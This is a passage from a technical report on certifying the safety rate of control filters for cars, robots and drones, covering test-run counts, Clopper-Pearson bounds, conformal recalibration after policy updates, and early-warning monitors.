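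With no failures, the condition becomes $(1-p)^N\le\delta$. For 99% safety at 95% confidence, $0.99^N$ must be at most 0.05, which takes 299 runs without a failure. The table gives the number of runs needed for other targets.

| Claimed safety rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The developers should choose a column before they start. If they plan for 299 clean runs, see a failure and extend the test to 473 runs, they have given the filter two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

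A good filter can fail a short test. A filter that fails in 0.5% of episodes, half the rate a 99% target allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

### Choosing the level after counting the failures

Tabbara and colleagues use the same Beta distribution to certify their switching filter, but derive it from conformal prediction. They score each test run by its smallest margin, with the sign reversed so that high scores mean danger. After counting $k$ failures, they set

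$$\alpha=\frac{k+1}{N+1},$$

which places the conformal threshold at the highest score among the safe runs. They conclude that the probability of a safe episode follows a Beta$(N-k,\,k+1)$ distribution.

The conformal theorem doesn't support this step because it requires the level to be fixed before anyone sees the scores. The Beta distribution of coverage also assumes a fixed rank, but here the rank depends on the number of failures. The quantity of interest is the safety rate of a frozen filter, which is a fixed number.

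The error matters for an intermediate claim in the proof, that the safety rate is at least $(N-k)/(N+1)$. Suppose the true rate is 96%. In 40% of tests with 50 runs, at most one run would fail, and the formula would give a lower bound of at least 96.1%, which is above the true rate. The claim is correct on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one test could rely on it and be wrong.

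The lower quantile of their Beta distribution is still a valid bound, because it is exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound is derived from the binomial distribution of the number of failures, so it already allows $k$ to vary. The 95% refers to how often the procedure gives a correct bound over repeated tests.

Only the lower end of the interval has this justification. If none of 50 runs fails, the 97.5% quantile of the Beta distribution is 99.95%, even though those runs can't rule out a perfectly safe filter. The upper Clopper-Pearson limit comes from a different distribution, Beta$(N-k+1,\,k)$.

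### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to episodes of the length tested. In a separate comparison, the adaptive filter from Zhou and colleagues was safe in all 120 cruise-control episodes after ten seconds but in only 87.5% after 50 seconds. If those episodes were independent, the ten-second results would have certified a safety rate of 97.5%. Extrapolating failures in proportion to episode length would also be wrong, because the safety rate had already fallen to 87.5% by 25 seconds and then stayed there.

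The risk of failure also accumulates with repeated use. A car that is safe in 99% of overtaking manoeuvres has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent manoeuvres.

Zhou and colleagues tested each filter in 2,400 episodes, but these combined 12 task policies with the same 200 starting conditions, so treating the episodes as independent would overstate the evidence. Each policy had 200 runs, and a certificate for a filter paired with one policy is little evidence about a filter paired with another.

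Any change to the filter voids the certificate, even one that seems to make the car safer. If two of 50 runs fail and the developers tighten the threshold, they need $N$ new runs. They can't keep the 48 successful runs and repeat only the other two, because some of the 48 might fail under the new threshold.

Choosing among several filters requires a similar correction. The best of the five single-critic highway filters failed once in 50 runs. If the researchers had tested only that filter, the lower bound on its success rate would be 90.9%. To keep 95% confidence after choosing the best of five, they could allow each filter's bound a 1% chance of being wrong, which lowers the bound to 87.4%.

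### Carrying a guarantee across an update

Collecting fresh runs after every change takes a lot of resources, so two papers propose ways to carry a guarantee over from the old policy to the new one. Both use *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which adds an allowance for the most that an outside influence could increase a score. Here, that influence is the developers' own update. If the new policy can raise an episode's score by at most $M$, and the old score is at most $q$, the new score is at most $q+M$.

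The 2025 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies this to the earlier example of the car and the pedestrian. The score is the largest error at any step in the pedestrian's predicted position. In each round, the developers record new episodes under a fixed driving plan and compute the quantile $q_j$ of their scores. They then choose a new safety radius $r_{j+1}$ and a new plan $\pi_{j+1}$ such that

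$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\beta_T\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|,$$

where the last factor is the largest change in the car's control input at any step. The constant $\beta_T$ limits how far such a change can move the pedestrian during an episode of $T$ steps.

With confidence $1-\delta$ over the recorded data, the new radius contains the pedestrian's whole path with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The car is then safe if the planner can find a path outside the radius. The developers also need a starting radius that is known to be valid and an upper limit on how strongly pedestrians react.

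The quantile has to be stricter than usual to give this confidence, with an error level of $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ instead of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this level is positive only if there are at least 150 episodes. With the exact Beta distribution, 29 episodes would be enough for the same confidence, using the largest score as the quantile, so much of the 150-episode requirement comes from the looseness of the formula.

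The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extends the idea to filters that adjust the control input at every moment, including the earlier system with reversed controls. To break the circle between the filter's margin $r$ and the model errors, they assume that changing the margin by one unit changes the largest error in an episode by at most $\kappa$. The next margin must then satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|.$$

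When $\kappa<1$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\ge r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j<r_j.\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\kappa=0.3$, the present margin is 2 and the new episodes give a quantile of 1.48. Simple recalibration would reduce the margin to 1.48, but the robust rule reduces it only to 1.6, because a change of 0.4 could raise the errors by 0.12. If the present margin is 1 and the new quantile is 1.35, the robust rule raises the margin to 1.5, because a change of 0.5 could raise the errors by 0.15.

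The rule can't help with reversed controls, where $\kappa$ is at least 2. Under the paper's assumptions, the margin is guaranteed to settle near a stable value only if $\kappa$ is below one third.

In one simulation, a robot had to cross a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the model of its motion was least accurate near the obstacles. The researchers ran 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration and 500 test episodes, using $\kappa=0.3$ and a target of 90% coverage over whole episodes.

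| Method | Episode coverage | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each round, no allowance | 87.2% | 100% |
| Robust update | 99.8% | 100% |

The robust rule restored coverage, and its margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within two rounds. The experiment gives no evidence that the rule prevents collisions, since none of the three methods had any. Coverage of 99.8% suggests the allowance was larger than necessary.

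The confidence level applies to each update separately. With 19 updates in the maze and a 5% error probability for each, the union bound guarantees only that the probability of all the updates being valid is at least 5%.

Long episodes are a problem for both methods because their sensitivity limits, like likelihood ratios, can grow exponentially with time. The 2026 paper suggests estimating the limit from data, although this reduces confidence somewhat.

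The update formula assumes that a small change in the margin makes only a small change in the control input. A filter that switches to a backup can violate this assumption, because a slight change in the threshold can replace full acceleration with hard braking. The formula therefore doesn't apply to most of the filters in this report without a different argument that the shift is limited.

Sometimes the shift is small for a reason specific to the task. Zhou and colleagues recalibrated their cruise-control filter on the largest error in each episode, which raised its bound from 0.092 to between 0.40 and 0.41. The number of safe episodes rose from 149 to 170 out of 180. The new bound held throughout 164 of the 180 episodes, and would have held throughout 165 under the old filter. The largest errors occurred when the car in front braked. That car didn't react to the filter, so the new threshold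 had little effect on these errors. Zhou and colleagues rightly treat this as an experimental result and say that a changed filter needs fresh calibration or another bound.

### Checking start states with a learned model

*Conformal safety analysis* certifies a policy by computing which states the system could reach under it. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a model of the system's motion and use it to predict the policy's path from a start state. They compare such predictions with real trajectories and use conformal prediction to put a region around each predicted state. A start state passes if none of the regions contains an unsafe state.

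They then check $N$ new start states. If a share $v$ of them passes, their theorem states that the probability of a safe episode is at least

$$\Big(v-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

The experiments used 1,000 calibration trajectories, 2,000 new start states, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Even if every start state passed, the formula would give only 82.9%. By comparison, 2,000 real episodes without a failure would certify 99.85% at 95% confidence. However, the model-based check can assess a start state without running the policy from it.

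The theorem also requires the stated coverage for every start state separately, but split conformal prediction gives coverage only on average over start states. The bound is easy to repair, because an episode can be unsafe only if its start state fails the check or the real path leaves the predicted regions. The safety rate is therefore at least the share of start states that pass, minus $\alpha$. With all 2,000 passing, this gives 87% after allowing for sampling error. This is higher than the original figure because $1-\delta$ is kept as a separate confidence level instead of being multiplied in. Like any split conformal guarantee, the new bound holds on average over calibration sets.

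Ma and colleagues compared two ways of covering a whole trajectory. The first split the error allowance evenly over the steps, which works for at most 100 steps with 1,000 calibration trajectories and a total allowance of 10%. The second took the largest weighted error in each trajectory, using 100 of the trajectories to choose the weights and the remaining 900 to compute the bound. Weights help when prediction errors grow over time, because an unweighted bound would be equally wide at every step. The two methods gave nearly the same result in most of the seven tasks because the trained systems' errors stayed fairly constant. The even split did better in one drone task.

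They also trained policies to pass the check. On a task where a cart balances a pole, they could certify their policy with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20. On some drone tasks, two of the other methods did just as well, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still, and a safety certificate doesn't measure whether the policy accomplishes its task.

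### Warnings that come early enough

*Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor to a trained policy to warn of failures during an episode. The user chooses how long before a failure the warning must come. The paper proves that, over whole episodes, the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below a chosen limit, provided that the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

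A simple rule for the overtaking car gives a guarantee of this type. Suppose the developers want six seconds' notice, or 60 steps. For each calibration episode that ends in a crash, they take the highest score the probability critic gave at least 60 steps before the crash. If the car crashed at step 150, only the first 90 steps count. They sort these scores and set the threshold as they would for single unsafe cases. A new episode that would end in a crash then has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of getting no timely warning. For $\alpha=0.05$, the developers need at least 19 crashes.

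This kind of guarantee partly avoids the feedback between threshold and data. Until the first warning, the task policy drives as it did in the calibration episodes, whatever the threshold. If a human then takes over, or the car stops for good, the guarantee about the warning still holds, but it doesn't cover whether the human or the backup can prevent the crash. If the filter later returns control to the task policy, the car may be in states that never occurred during calibration.

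Monitoring a whole episode also creates more chances for false alarms. If each step of a safe drive has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a warning, 18% of 200-step drives will trigger at least one. Katz and colleagues train the monitor to reduce false alarms. In small problems where they could compute the lowest possible false-alarm rate, their method came close to it. They also tested it on simulated walking humanoids and on drones avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a warning rose fairly gradually.

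### The price of another test

A test of 299 runs may take a few minutes in a simulator. On a road, a filter that fails in 1% of episodes would fail three times on average during the same test, with a 95% chance of failing at least once. Demonstrating 99.9% safety takes ten times as many runs.

The developers can limit the harm by using a test that allows no failures and stopping at the first one, so that each attempt causes at most one failure. If a filter fails, they will probably change it and try again. Each attempt has up to a 5% chance of approving a filter that doesn't meet the target, so after ten attempts with inadequate filters, the chance of having approved one could be 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% over ten attempts would take 528 runs without a failure each time, instead of 299.

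Testing in simulation avoids harming anyone, but the resulting certificate applies only to the simulator. If simulated drivers brake more gently than real ones, running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

Another way to need fewer runs is to choose the most informative ones. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) starts with a learned map of the states from which a policy will succeed. It simulates the policy from states near the map's boundary, where the map is most likely to be wrong, and updates the map after each result. Each choice depends on earlier results, so the samples are no longer independent and the ordinary binomial certificate doesn't apply.

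Their guarantee depends instead on how many states the method had to select from a large random pool before it stopped. If a map built from a few selected states seems accurate on the rest of the pool, it is unlikely to have learned only the peculiarities of those states. The method uses a separate calibration set to check its estimate of where the map is wrong, and the final bound on the map's error rate adds an allowance for mistakes in that estimate.

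Deglurkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables and runs of 30 steps. It needed fewer samples than two methods that only shift the map's cut-off, and it produced a more accurate map. They also saved samples by using the same calibration set throughout. That set influences which states the method selects, and they rely on this dependence being weak. Like the level-set guarantee, their guarantee applies to states drawn uniformly from the state space, not to the states that a filtered drone visits.
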